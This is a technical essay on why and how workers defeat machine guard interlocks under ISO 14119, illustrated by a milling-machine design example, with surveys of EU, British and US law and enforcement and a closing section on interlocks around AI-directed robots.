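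ISO's table addresses the risk of someone unscrewing the actuator by requiring non-detachable fixing at every coding level. Designers and fitters often ignore this requirement. According to DGUV, switch manufacturers supply single-use screws, which can't be unscrewed, but machine manufacturers usually don't fit them. One likely reason, not given in the guide, is that a door needs adjusting after its first trial runs, and a fitter who has already used the single-use screws would have to drill them out. The fitter could use ordinary screws for the trial and replace them before delivery, but this is easy to forget.

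However the actuator is fixed to the door, an operator can use a spare. The 2024 edition counts spare actuators as readily available objects, so a designer has to assume that the operator can get one. DGUV forbids manufacturers to deliver spare actuators with a machine under any circumstances, but a maintenance department can still order one later. Omron's *Prevent Device Defeat with Type 4 High-Coded Door Switches* (2022), a white paper from a company that sells such switches, describes operators who use spare actuators to save time or to speed up troubleshooting.

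Shielding, hidden mounting and monitoring still help when a matching spare actuator is available, but high coding does not. This is a weakness in the table, because ISO drops the requirement for one of those measures once the coding is high. Dropping it is reasonable only if nobody can easily get an actuator with the right code. High coding makes this possible because each spare works on only one door, so a firm needs to control only the few spares that match its doors. With a low-coded switch, it would have to control every actuator of that model in the building.

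A firm can control spare actuators by keeping them in a locked cupboard, recording which door each belongs to, and giving one out only in exchange for the broken part. A manufacturer can help by asking for the machine's serial number before it sells a coded spare. Both measures are inexpensive but depend on the firm, and a workshop where the foreman ignores defeat will probably not guard its spares well either.

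Keys need the same care, especially master keys, which can work several locks with different codes. Even if the locks are sound, a second key allows someone to start the machine while the door is open. According to Fortress Safety, the new annex on trapped keys covers key reproduction and coding that prevents two devices from accidentally sharing an identical key. The German insurers' 2014 guide to interlocks excluded trapped-key systems, but DGUV's *Auswahl und Anbringung von Schlüsseltransfersystemen* (2026) now covers how to choose and mount them.

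### Magnetic locks and the delayed restart

Some guard locks hold the door with an electromagnet instead of a bolt. If a person pulls harder than the magnet, the door opens. The control system detects this and stops the machine, but the person may reach the cutter while it is still running down. Apfeld explains that forcing a bolt damages the lock, and the firm has to replace it. Forcing a magnetic lock does no damage, so an operator could do it every time he didn't want to wait.

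ISO deals with this by delaying the restart. After somebody has forced the door, the machine must stay out of action for about as long as a repair to a damaged bolt would take. Görnemann lists three ways to meet the requirement:

- the lock prevents a reset for 10 minutes
- the lock reports a fault that only repair or replacement can clear
- the machine's control system causes a similar delay

On the example machine, the spindle takes 15 seconds to run down. An operator who forces the door saves at most that time and then waits 10 minutes, which is as long as 40 normal run-downs. He opens the door three times a shift to clear chips, so 40 run-downs are about 13 shifts' worth of waiting. The rule removes the benefit of forcing the lock without making it physically harder, so it is closer to the third step than to the fourth.

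The rule doesn't deter an operator who has just finished the last part of the day and doesn't need to restart. It also doesn't protect anyone who forces the door, because the spindle is still turning when the door opens. The lock must therefore be strong enough to resist being forced. ISO requires the control system to monitor the holding force and asks for a safety factor of 1.3. If the designer finds that a person can pull on this door with 1,000 newtons, the magnet has to hold at least 1,300. A weak lock would also annoy people who had no intention of defeating it, since an impatient tug on the handle could delay them by 10 minutes.

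The same idea appears in rules for emergency releases, which let people outside the machine open a locked door without tools when somebody is in danger. DGUV's 2014 guide says that getting the machine ready to run again afterwards must take as much effort as a repair. People then have little reason to use the release for ordinary access.

### A device for the milling machine

The designer now has to replace the plain tongue switch or protect it. Either option must include guard locking, because the spindle takes 15 seconds to run down and a hand can reach the cutter in about one second. She prefers a bolt to a magnet, so the rule on delayed restart doesn't apply. The motivation to defeat the interlock will stay "present" in her scoring table whichever device she buys.

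She compares two interlocks that would meet the minimum requirements of the 2013 table. The first is a low-coded tongue switch. She has to rivet the tongue to the door and add one more measure, so she mounts the switch inside the frame behind a cover. The second is a high-coded radio-tag switch, which only requires her to rivet the tag to the door. The machine and the prices and times below are invented, and the comparison uses a cost of €60 for an hour of lost production.

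| | Low-coded tongue switch (Type 2) | High-coded radio-tag switch (Type 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Additional measures | riveted tongue, hidden switch | riveted tag |
| Cost of parts, including bolt lock | €200 | €320 |
| Effect of chips | can collect in the slot | no slot |
| Replacement actuator | any dealer has one | must match the code, or the firm replaces the switch too |
| Lost production if the actuator breaks | 4 hours, €240 | 16 hours, €960 |
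| The same, with a spare in the locked cupboard | 1 hour, €60 | 1 hour, €60 |

The radio-tag switch costs €120 more to buy, but a single broken tag could cost the firm €720 more in lost production, because a dealer can't stock every code. Ordinary tongues are easy to get, which makes an ordinary switch easy to repair as well as easy to defeat. Keeping a matching spare tag under lock and key removes the difference in downtime, and the designer should say so in the manual. Under DGUV's rule, the spare must be ordered separately after delivery.

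A long wait for parts is also a safety problem. If a broken tag stops a machine for two days, everyone in the workshop, probably including the foreman, has a strong reason to bypass the interlock, even one designed to be hard to defeat. Tongue switches have a similar problem, because chips in the slot could cause faults that keep stopping the machine. ISO's basic rules require a cover over the slot or a mounting position that keeps dust out, but either measure may be inadequate on a machine that throws chips all day.

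For this machine, the radio-tag switch is the better choice, more because of the chips than the coding. If the firm is unlikely to keep a matching spare, as many small firms may be, the hidden tongue switch is the safer purchase. The designer could also fit both and have the control system compare them. She would need to do something similar if the risk assessment called for performance level e, which according to Görnemann generally requires two interlocks on a door. Omron accepts that combining a guard lock with a separate radio-tag switch is valid but calls it poor value, citing the extra part numbers and the downtime when a switch goes out of alignment. Omron sells the single-switch alternative, but its points about cost are plausible, and a second switch is hard to justify when defeating the interlock would save only two minutes a shift.

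Status monitoring is worth adding even though the table doesn't require it at high coding. The operator must open the door to change the workpiece, so the switch should register one opening between parts. If it has signalled "closed" since the previous program began, the control system prompts the operator to open and close the door before the next program starts. This check takes no more than one part to detect an actuator left in the switch, and it works even if the firm loses control of its spares. It will sometimes prompt the operator unnecessarily, for instance when he runs a second cut on the same workpiece. Clearing the prompt should then take five seconds at the door, not a call to the service department, or the check will become another reason to defeat the interlock.

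## Checking and enforcing the requirement

The milling machine's designer followed ISO 14119 when she scored the tasks, added an observation mode and riveted a coded tag to the door, but the law did not require her to use the standard. According to the European annex in BSI's *BS EN ISO 14119:2025* (2025), it is "one voluntary means of conforming" to European machinery law, so she could have chosen another. She must still comply with that law, and the firm that buys the machine has separate legal duties.

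### What the law demands of a manufacturer

Until 19 January 2027, the EU's machinery directive, 2006/42/EC, applies through the national laws of member states. Its first annex lists the essential health and safety requirements for machines. When the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). An authority that considers the machine unsafe has to prove it. A manufacturer that does not follow the standard has to explain in its own documents how the machine meets the same requirements.

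The European annex in BSI's *BS EN ISO 14119:2025+A11:2026* (2026) links clause 8, the clause on defeat, with three of those requirements.

| Requirement | What the directive demands, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1.1.2, safety integration | people can operate, adjust and maintain the machine safely, even under reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| 1.4.2.2, interlocked guards | dangerous functions can't start until the guard is closed, and stop when it opens |
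| 1.6.1, maintenance | adjustment and maintenance points lie outside the danger zone, and people can work on the machine at a standstill where possible |

The directive defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This is the closest the directive comes to addressing the incentive to defeat an interlock. An operator who has to find a vibrating tool but can't see it with the door closed can be expected to defeat the interlock if he has a spare tongue in his pocket. A manufacturer who overlooked that task would have trouble showing that it met requirement 1.1.2, even if it hadn't used ISO 14119. But the directive doesn't require manufacturers to go through the tasks and score the benefits of defeating the interlock, so a manufacturer may reach the same result by another method.

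The annex leaves out two requirements that matter for defeat. Requirement 1.4.1 says that guards must not be easy to bypass and must obstruct the view of the process as little as possible. Requirement 1.2.5 covers mode selection, which the designer needed for her observation mode. A designer who follows clause 8 exactly therefore gains no presumption of conformity with the sentence in the directive that deals most directly with defeat. She has to rely on another standard, such as the one for milling machines, or argue conformity herself. Future annexes should make such gaps easier to spot, because a new template will require a full list of the essential requirements, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

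The presumption also has a condition, set out in the British government's current list of standards with legal effect, the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026). For standards like ISO 14119, which deal with one type of safeguard, a manufacturer gains the presumption only when a standard for its kind of machine, or its own risk assessment, shows that the chosen solution is adequate, so buying a high-coded switch and citing ISO 14119 is not enough.

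The manufacturer of an ordinary metal-cutting milling machine signs its own declaration of conformity, and nobody outside the company has to check the machine against the requirement before it is sold.

### Which edition counts, and until when

The European Commission cited the 2025 European edition near the end of the directive's term. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), which was published in the Official Journal and took effect on 7 September 2026, added EN ISO 14119:2025 and amendment A11:2026 to the list in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023). As recently as August, IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* had described the citation as in doubt because ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, were suing over free public access to harmonised standards.

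Amendment A11 revises the European annex and changes nothing about interlocks. The table that links clauses to legal requirements has the same rows as before. A second table, which lists other standards that ISO 14119 relies on, has a new title and now gives a date for ISO 13855, which ISO had not yet published when the earlier version was printed. The amendment still belongs in a manufacturer's declaration because the Commission cited the standard as amended.

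The September decision added the new edition without deleting the 2013 one from the same part of the list, so either edition seems to give the presumption of conformity for now, though not for long.

| Market and date | Edition that gives a presumption of conformity |
|---|---|
| EU, before 7 September 2026 | 2013 |
| EU, 7 September 2026 to 19 January 2027 | 2025 with A11, and apparently still 2013 |
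| EU, from 20 January 2027 | whatever the Commission cites under the new regulation |
| Great Britain, on 8 August 2026 | 2013 |

BSI has withdrawn the 2013 edition as a British standard, but that was the edition on the British government's list in August. A manufacturer that sells in both markets should check its design against both texts.

Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the Commission's old list of harmonised standards lapses at the same time. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the regulation applies directly in every member state and has no transition period. Machines that follow a listed standard will still be presumed to meet the requirements it covers, as the European Commission restated in a request for new standards, but the Commission has to cite each standard again. IBF Solutions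 expects the first list before the end of 2026, with restrictions on standards that don't fully cover the new requirements. In April the review of about 670 standards was nearly complete, according to the European Commission, and stakeholders proposed settling disagreements between reviewers by taking the most restrictive option. If the list came late, manufacturers would temporarily lose the presumption but would still have to meet every requirement.

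The regulation's requirements on defeat are much the same as the directive's. Manufacturers must still allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, guards must still not be easy to bypass, and the text does not require an assessment of the incentives to defeat interlocks. Gowling WLG reports that foreseeable misuse will now include malicious acts by third parties. This change is aimed at cyber-attacks and does not affect the case of the milling machine operator, whose use of a spare tongue already counted as foreseeable misuse.

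The new requirement 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, is more useful to an inspector because it obliges machines to collect evidence of interventions in their software, whether legitimate or not. Someone who bypasses the door interlock by changing the control program should therefore leave a trace, unlike someone who uses a spare actuator tongue.

The regulation may also limit designers' freedom to replace a troublesome door with a light barrier. Doing so could remove an incentive for defeat, since people seem to defeat light barriers far less often than doors. At the April meeting, France argued that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design, conflicts with the regulation. The draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards aren't practical, but France reads the regulation as requiring physical barriers against certain mechanical hazards.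 According to the European Commission, some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only compliant solution, and the meeting agreed that the draft needed improvement. If the French reading prevails, some designers will have to keep the door and do more to reduce people's reasons for opening it.

### What employers must do

The firm that buys the milling machine has duties of its own, which continue for as long as people use it.

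Germany's ordinance on the safe use of work equipment, the *Betriebssicherheitsverordnung*, requires employers to ensure that safeguards work and can't easily be defeated or bypassed. Employers must also assess the risks of the equipment, and should begin before they choose and buy it. The ordinance doesn't mention incentives, but its technical rule TRBS 1151 follows the same procedure as ISO 14119. Employers who follow a technical rule can presume that they meet the ordinance on that point, while those who depart from the rule must achieve the same protection by other means. Of the three countries, Germany therefore comes closest to obliging employers to assess the incentive to defeat a safeguard.

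In Britain the main text is the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998. Regulation 11 requires employers to prevent access to dangerous parts, or to stop the parts before anyone reaches them. Guards must not be "easily bypassed or disabled", and must not unduly restrict the operator's view of the operating cycle where that view is needed. Poor visibility is among the most common reasons people give for defeating interlocks, so an employer who lets a guard's window become too scratched to see through may be in breach even if nobody has tampered with the interlock. Employers must also carry out a general risk assessment, but no provision requires them to score the incentives to defeat interlocks.

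Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an operator who intentionally or recklessly interferes with a safety device commits an offence. The act also requires designers and manufacturers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that equipment for use at work is safe to set, use, clean and maintain. A British authority could therefore use this act, as well as the regulations that implement the directive, against the designer of an impractical interlock.

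American federal law is the furthest from ISO 14119. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to guard machines, under rule 1910.212 of its general industry standards. Its lockout rule, 1910.147, requires them to cut off and lock a machine's energy supply when a worker must remove or bypass a guard to service it. The rule exempts minor tool changes and adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to it, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. An employer who adds a slow setup mode might be relying on that exemption. Neither rule requires employers to consider why a worker would want to remove or bypass the guard, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act doesn't regulate the manufacturers who design the machines.

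| | Germany | Great Britain | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer must keep safeguards working | yes | yes | yes |
| Employer must make defeat difficult | yes | yes | no express general rule |
| Employer must assess the incentive | in effect, through a technical rule | not expressly, but necessary views must stay clear | no |
| Safety law reaches the designer | yes, through EU machinery law | yes | no, though injured workers can sue |

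### What a buyer or inspector should ask to see

A buyer has no legal right to see the manufacturer's assessment of incentives. Under the directive, the manual and the declaration of conformity come with the machine, while the technical file, which documents the risk assessment, stays with the manufacturer. National authorities can demand the file with a reasoned request, and they have grounds to doubt that the machine conforms if the manufacturer fails to produce it. A buyer who wants the same documents has to require them in the contract, preferably before the price is settled.

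For the milling machine, these are the documents worth asking for.

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Task list | setup, fault-finding, cleaning and repair as separate rows, not only machining |
| Completed incentive table | the name of the operator who gave the marks, and a reason for each 0 |
| Reasons for each operating mode | the task that needs it, and why a window, camera or sensor would not do |
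| Reasons for each device | the type, the coding level and the additional measures chosen |
| Instructions on spares | how to order a matching tag, who may hold it, and confirmation that none came with the machine |

A signed but empty table should worry a buyer more than one with several "present" results, which at least shows that somebody checked.

The last row of the table needs some care because the directive requires the manual to specify spare parts that affect safety. The manufacturer therefore can't leave the tag out of the manual, but it can give the part number and ordering procedure without including a spare.

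*Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019) contains a checklist from IFA, which also published the scoring table. The checklist has 26 questions, each answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". A "no" points to a possible incentive or another cause of defeat. Forms at the back have space for the chosen measure, its completion date and initials.

Five of the questions deal with buying the machine. One is whether the buyer has written a complete specification, including setup, fault clearance, cleaning and repair. Another is who worked on it, with safety professionals, operators, setters and maintenance staff listed. The manufacturer should respond with its own specification, which the buyer checks as far as possible when accepting the machine.

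The next six questions ask whether people can do every job on the machine safely. If they set it up while it runs with a guard open, Otto requires three things together: the automatic control is off, speed or power is reduced where possible, and the operator uses an enabling device with step-by-step movement or an electronic handwheel. For adjustments during the process, one measure from a list is enough, such as controls outside the danger zone. Question 9, the most revealing for the milling machine, asks whether people can clear all foreseeable faults without defeating a safeguard. Before the redesign, they could not.

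Five more questions cover the safeguards. One is whether the operator can still see the process where necessary. If not, the manufacturer must provide a peephole, camera, mirror or something similar. Another is whether the machine arrived without spare actuators and with its own actuator inseparably attached. Otto wants firms to collect any spares in circulation and lock them away or destroy them.

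The largest group has ten questions on training and leadership. They cover rules for using machines and the consequences of breaking them, regular checks by superiors, and a named person for workers to contact when they can't do a job. The final question is whether managers have clear instructions to prioritize reported incentives. This group is the only part of the checklist that a manufacturer can't answer, and it reflects Otto's view that design alone can't always prevent defeat over a service life of 20 years or more.

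The checklist is better at finding gaps than at testing claims. A salesman may tick "yes" to question 9 in good faith because he has never had to find a fault in the machine. A buyer can test the answer by asking for a demonstration at the factory. The buyer brings an operator, names three awkward jobs and watches the manufacturer's fitter do them with the interlock working. If the fitter reaches for a spare tongue to bypass the interlock, as manufacturers' staff sometimes do, the buyer has found a problem that the checklist missed.

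An inspector at a workshop can use the same method with the firm's own operator. "Show me how you set up a new part" is a better opening than "Is this interlock ever defeated?", which invites a denial. A few physical signs are worth checking too:

- a key left permanently in the mode selector
- bright scratches round the actuator's fixings
- a window too dull to see through
- a drawer with loose tongues or tags in it

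Purchase records can also help. If a firm has two doors with tongue switches and has ordered eight tongues in a year without reporting a breakage, operators may have broken some by accident, but the inspector should ask where the extra tongues are.

### The enforcement record

Public enforcement figures are far less precise than the surveys of defeat. In its preliminary count for the year to September 2024, OSHA recorded 2,443 violations of the lockout rule and 1,541 of the machine-guarding rule, both among its ten most-cited standards that year. From January 2025 the maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The counts include missing guards, absent procedures and untrained workers, so the number of defeated interlocks can't be determined from them.

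In Britain, too, the charge usually doesn't distinguish an employer who let operators defeat an interlock from one who never fitted a guard, because both are charged under regulation 11 or the 1974 act. Only the records of individual cases could show how often courts punish employers for defeat, and how heavily.

Market surveillance authorities oversee manufacturers by checking products on sale, and can order changes or withdrawals. In April 2026 the European Commission told its machinery experts that these authorities lack the resources for adequate enforcement, and that the existing rules fail to keep non-compliant products off the market, which disadvantages European firms that obey the law. A proposal for new rules was due in the third quarter of that year. National machinery authorities reported to the same meeting on topics including electric scooters, electric bikes and the standard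 for mobile lifting platforms, but the summary did not mention interlocks.

Those minutes mention no action against a manufacturer for failing to remove an incentive to defeat an interlock. But they cover only one meeting, so authorities may have taken such action in other cases, and an informal agreement to change a design might leave no public record.

Authorities do act on design when a hazard shows up in accident data. At the same meeting, France formally objected to the standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing accidents in which machines overturned. In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade has restricted the standard for high-pressure water jet machines, partly because it doesn't fully address the ergonomics of the operator's controls. People defeat interlocks for similar reasons. An authority could in principle object in the same way to a machine standard that leaves operators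 no safe mode for clearing a jam, and the result would affect every manufacturer who uses the standard.

Injured workers have sued manufacturers over safeguards that got in the way of the work. The best-known American case is probably *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, which New York's highest court decided in 1980. A plastics firm had bought a moulding machine with an interlocked safety gate and used it to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord. The closed gate blocked the cord, so the firm cut a hole in its transparent panel. The interlock still let the machine run because the gate was shut, and a 17-year-old operator injured his hand when it went through the hole.

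The machine's design had given the firm a clear incentive to bypass the gate. The court still ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that the manufacturer had no duty to make a machine whose safety features nobody could circumvent, and that the firm's substantial alteration had caused the injury. A designer following ISO 14119 would have asked what the firm planned to make, and might have supplied a gate with a slot wide enough for the cord but too narrow for a hand.

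In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim over a forklift truck with a removable overhead guard go ahead because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the truck to work without the guard. By analogy, a manufacturer whose fitters give the operator a spare tongue and show them where to put it would be in a weaker position than Reed-Prentice was. Both cases concern compensation under the law of one American state, so they don't settle what a European authority could require.

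### Why employers are the easier target

A case against the employer is easier to make than one against the designer. After an accident, the inspector can photograph the spare tongue in the switch as evidence that the employer failed that day in its duty to keep the safeguard working. To make a case against the designer, the inspector would have to reconstruct which tasks the operator could not do with the door shut and show that the manufacturer could have foreseen them, perhaps for a machine that left the factory 15 years ago. The employer's duties also apply every day, while the manufacturer must meet the essential requirements when it puts the machine on the market.

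The presumption of conformity also helps the manufacturer, as does the division of work between authorities. The official who visits after an accident often works for a labour inspectorate or an insurer, but market surveillance authorities, which may be in another country, are responsible for acting on the design.

Accident investigators may also not record the evidence needed to show that a machine's design contributed to an accident. In April the European Commission heard an update on a study of accident data for high-risk machinery, which has had inconsistent national figures and limited detail to work with. Stakeholders asked for each accident's root cause, and specifically whether the machine was at fault, and the member states agreed. If a report records only "interlock defeated", the employer and the operator look like the whole cause. Asking what task the operator was doing at the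 time would often point to the machine.

### Should authorities act against designers?

The case for stricter action against manufacturers starts from the reasons people give for defeating safeguards. They often say the machine makes a task difficult. An employer can discipline an operator, but it can't easily add a better window or a new mode to a machine it didn't build. The new regulation also discourages such changes, because a firm that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations. If the manufacturer sells 400 of these milling machines, one change to the drawings improves all of them, whereas an inspector would have to visit each workshop.

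Unions and worker representatives tend to favour moving responsibility in this direction. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece about AI in machinery, argues that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be accountable for new risks at work. That group includes employers, so the argument protects operators more than it shifts blame from employers to manufacturers.

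However, an authority would have poor evidence, because nobody has published a test of the scoring table. Fines based on a "present" result would punish manufacturers for honesty, and other designers would then enter zeros throughout. Designers also can't foresee every job that a customer will invent, as the bead-moulding firm showed. Manufacturers afraid of penalties might add an open-door mode to every machine, which is what the British committee feared about mode 3. Employers could also blame the design when workers defeated interlocks out of habit.

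These objections apply strongly to penalties for a "present" result, but much less to two narrower kinds of action. An authority could ask for evidence that the manufacturer had looked for incentives at all, by clause 8 or another method, and treat a lack of evidence as a fault in the risk assessment. It could also act on tasks that nobody can do with the safeguard in place. Instead of using the scoring table, it would name the task, such as finding the source of vibration in a cut, and ask the manufacturer to demonstrate it with the interlock working. If the manufacturer can't, then under DGUV's reading of European law the machine should never have carried the CE mark.

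Labour inspectors who find a defeated interlock could report the machine model and the task to the market surveillance authority. One report proves little, because the firm may be careless. But if five unconnected workshops have defeated the door interlock on the same model to do the same job, carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and the authority has a reason to demand the manufacturer's technical file.

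## People who work beside AI-directed robots

Some robots now follow a learned model instead of a fixed program. A worker might type "put the bottles in the crate", and software called the planner chooses each movement. A separate control system carries out the safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a door. When the robot drops a bottle or jams its gripper, a person usually has to fix the problem and may have the same kind of reason to defeat an interlock as the milling machine's operator had when chips filled the pocket. ISO 14119 directly covers this situation only if the robot stands behind an interlocked guard.

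### Robots in fenced cells

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Part 2 covers the integration of robot applications and cells, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal (ISO, 2025). The integrator, the firm that turns a robot into a working cell, therefore usually chooses the fence and its door, and has the role that the designer had for the milling machine.

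The integrator may also choose not to fit a fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), a trade-magazine article, explains that a "robot cell" can instead rely on scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. ISO 14119 applies to any interlocked door the integrator does fit, except where Part 2 sets its own requirement.

The switch only detects whether the door is closed, so a spare tongue defeats it whether a learned model or a program moves the arm. The integrator can therefore use the four steps, the scoring table and the rules on coding as they stand. But a learned model changes what people need to do inside the cell and how often.

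The modes for that work come from Part 1 of ISO 10218. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American standards body ANSI, Part 1 covers automatic mode, manual mode at reduced speed and manual mode at high speed. Its rules for the mode selector match those of the machinery directive. People also call the reduced-speed mode "teach" mode, because they use it to program a robot by hand. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, one interviewee calls the new handling of speeds in this mode a particularly welcome change.

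### Robots without a fence

A mobile robot in a warehouse aisle may have no guard. Without a guard there is no interlock, so ISO 14119 does not apply, and taping over the robot's scanner is not "defeat" as the standard defines it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation does apply, because its rule against easy bypassing covers protective devices, such as scanners, as well as guards.

The regulation gives manufacturers of autonomous mobile machines two options, which they can combine. The machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. An enclosed zone may again need an interlocked gate, which ISO 14119 would cover. If the machine relies on detection devices alone, only the standard's reasoning about why people defeat safeguards still applies.

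Suppose a mobile robot stops whenever someone comes within two metres, and 90 people walk past it in a shift. At 20 seconds a stop, it loses 30 minutes. The shift leader is responsible for the robot's output and knows the password for its settings, so she has a reason to reduce the stopping distance to half a metre. She gets the 30 minutes back, while the people who walk past bear the risk and don't know the setting has changed. Moving the robot's route away from the main aisle would remove most of the stops. Restricting the password is worthwhile only after that change.

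Respondents to the German survey of 2020 to 2022 reported much less defeat of light barriers and similar devices than of movable guards. This gives little reassurance about robots in open spaces, because a light barrier on a fixed machine normally reacts to the person working there, while a mobile robot's scanner reacts to everyone passing by and can stop the robot needlessly. Needless stops were among the incentives for defeat that Haghighi and colleagues found most often in the literature.

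### The draft standard for balancing robots

Robots that balance on legs or wheels pose a further problem because they can fall over. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found in a report on humanoid robots that most existing robot standards assume the machine is fixed or statically stable. According to the proposal for a new standard that BSI published for comment, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings, and ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes balancing machines.

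In June 2026 ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under review. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, however many legs, wheels or arms they have, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, for instance by remote control. A robot that normally walks by itself, but which a person steers for an hour to record a demonstration, is presumably still covered, though the wording does not settle this.

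ZDNet Korea's news report *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, as saying that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on an ISO standard for walking robots. They aimed to publish it around May 2028, about 16 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until it is published, manufacturers of walking robots have no dedicated ISO standard to follow and must show in some other way that their robots meet the regulation.

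DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the text as a German and European standard, which would let the European Commission cite it later. Part 2, on integrating these robots into a workplace, is still to come. It will probably matter more to people nearby, because the integrator decides where they walk and how they reach the robot. ISO has a separate working draft for industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance, and plans to split it in the same way.

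Franklin named a fall after a loss of power as a hazard that the new standard must consider. Such a fall can also give operators a reason to defeat an interlock. Suppose a walking robot works behind a fence, and opening the gate cuts its power. The robot falls, and two people need 15 minutes to stand it up and restart it. If the operator has to go in four times a shift, the restarts take an hour, which the operator could save by leaving a spare tongue in the gate switch.

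The integrator can remove most of this incentive by making the robot kneel before its power goes off, with guard locking to keep the gate shut until the robot is down. Alternatively, the integrator can stop the robot but keep its balance control powered. The regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on where operations require it, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

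### New tasks for people

The designer of the milling machine could list everything it would do, but nobody can do that for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, because the customer may give it a new job every week. Listing what people do around the robot is more practical, because most of those tasks stay the same whether the robot is packing bottles or folding towels, and they are the reason people go to the guard door.

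The robot's own task still affects the danger, since a gripper holding a knife is more dangerous than one holding a towel. Under the Machinery Regulation, the control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", so a manufacturer can't sell such a robot for "anything the customer asks". A buyer should get the defined tasks in writing and review the human tasks again before giving the robot a job with new hazards, such as sharp or heavy objects.

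Four tasks are new, or much more common than with ordinary robots.

| Task | Gain from defeating the interlock | Redesign to try first | Mode if the person must be near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating a movement | close view at working speed | controls and cameras outside the fence | manual mode with an enabling device |
| Recovering from a failed attempt | no stop and restart | automatic retries, a chute for dropped parts | reduced speed, to move the gripper off a jammed part |
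| Resetting the scene | no door to open between attempts | a turntable with one half outside the fence | none, since the person can work outside |
| Supervising remotely | no need to send someone to shut the door before a restart | better cameras, a colleague close by | remote stop, start and move to a safe position |

To **demonstrate** a movement, a person steers the arm by hand or with a controller while the system records it, and developers train the model on the recordings. Recordings made in the reduced-speed mode show slow movements. If the developers need movements at working speed and the cell has no suitable mode, the incentive to defeat the interlock is "high" in DGUV's terms, as it was when the milling operator had to watch the cut. The manual high-speed mode may help, but only if its conditions allow the person to stand close enough to see the gripper. Controls outside the fence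 avoid the problem if the cameras show enough for the person to steer the arm.

**Recovery** is like removing chips from the milling machine. The regulation requires manufacturers to limit the need for operator intervention and to make unavoidable intervention easy and safe. Where parts are likely to jam, manufacturers must, when appropriate, supply the tools to free them safely.

**Resetting** means putting objects back so that the robot can try again, either to collect training data or to test a new model. It may well be the strongest of the four incentives. Suppose a technician runs 300 attempts in a day. Each takes the robot 30 seconds, and he needs 10 seconds to put the parts back. If opening and closing the door and restarting the robot take another 20 seconds each time, the interlock adds 100 minutes to his day, about a fifth of an eight-hour shift. With a turntable, he could lay out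 the next set of parts outside the fence while the robot works on the current set.

Much of the work beside AI-directed robots probably takes place in laboratories. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so some of the strongest incentives to defeat interlocks may arise on machines it does not cover. Laboratories still have an employer's duties towards their technicians.

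Remote supervision keeps the supervisor out of danger but can put others at risk, such as a cleaner who is inside the cell when the supervisor restarts the robot. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation restricts the supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position. The machine must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. The control system should therefore block a remote start if it detects that somebody has defeated a scanner. Guiding the gripper through a difficult pick goes beyond these actions, so the manufacturer would have to provide it as a separate remote-control function.

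The machine also may not run while the supervisory function is inactive. A firm that wants its robots to work through the night therefore has an incentive to leave the screen logged in with nobody in front of it, much as workshops leave the key in the mode selector. Asking supervisors to confirm their presence every few minutes would make this harder but could be tiresome, and the regulation also tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. An alarm that calls the supervisor when a robot needs help would be a better way to discourage unattended screens without requiring such concentration.

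### How the failure rate creates an incentive

The incentive to defeat an interlock on an ordinary machine depends mostly on the design, but on an AI-directed robot it also depends on how often the model fails. In a hypothetical cell with an interlocked door, a robot makes 200 picks a shift, and 95% of them succeed. Somebody has to enter after each of the 10 failures, and each entry takes 60 seconds including the stop and restart, so entries take 10 minutes a shift.

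The supplier then installs a new model, leaving the door, switch and fence unchanged. The new model handles a wider range of parts but succeeds in only 90% of picks. The success rate has fallen by about a twentieth, while failures have doubled to 20 and lost time has doubled to 20 minutes.

| Success rate | Entries per shift | Time lost in one cell | Time lost for one person who looks after six cells |
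|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 10 | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 90% | 20 | 20 minutes | 2 hours |

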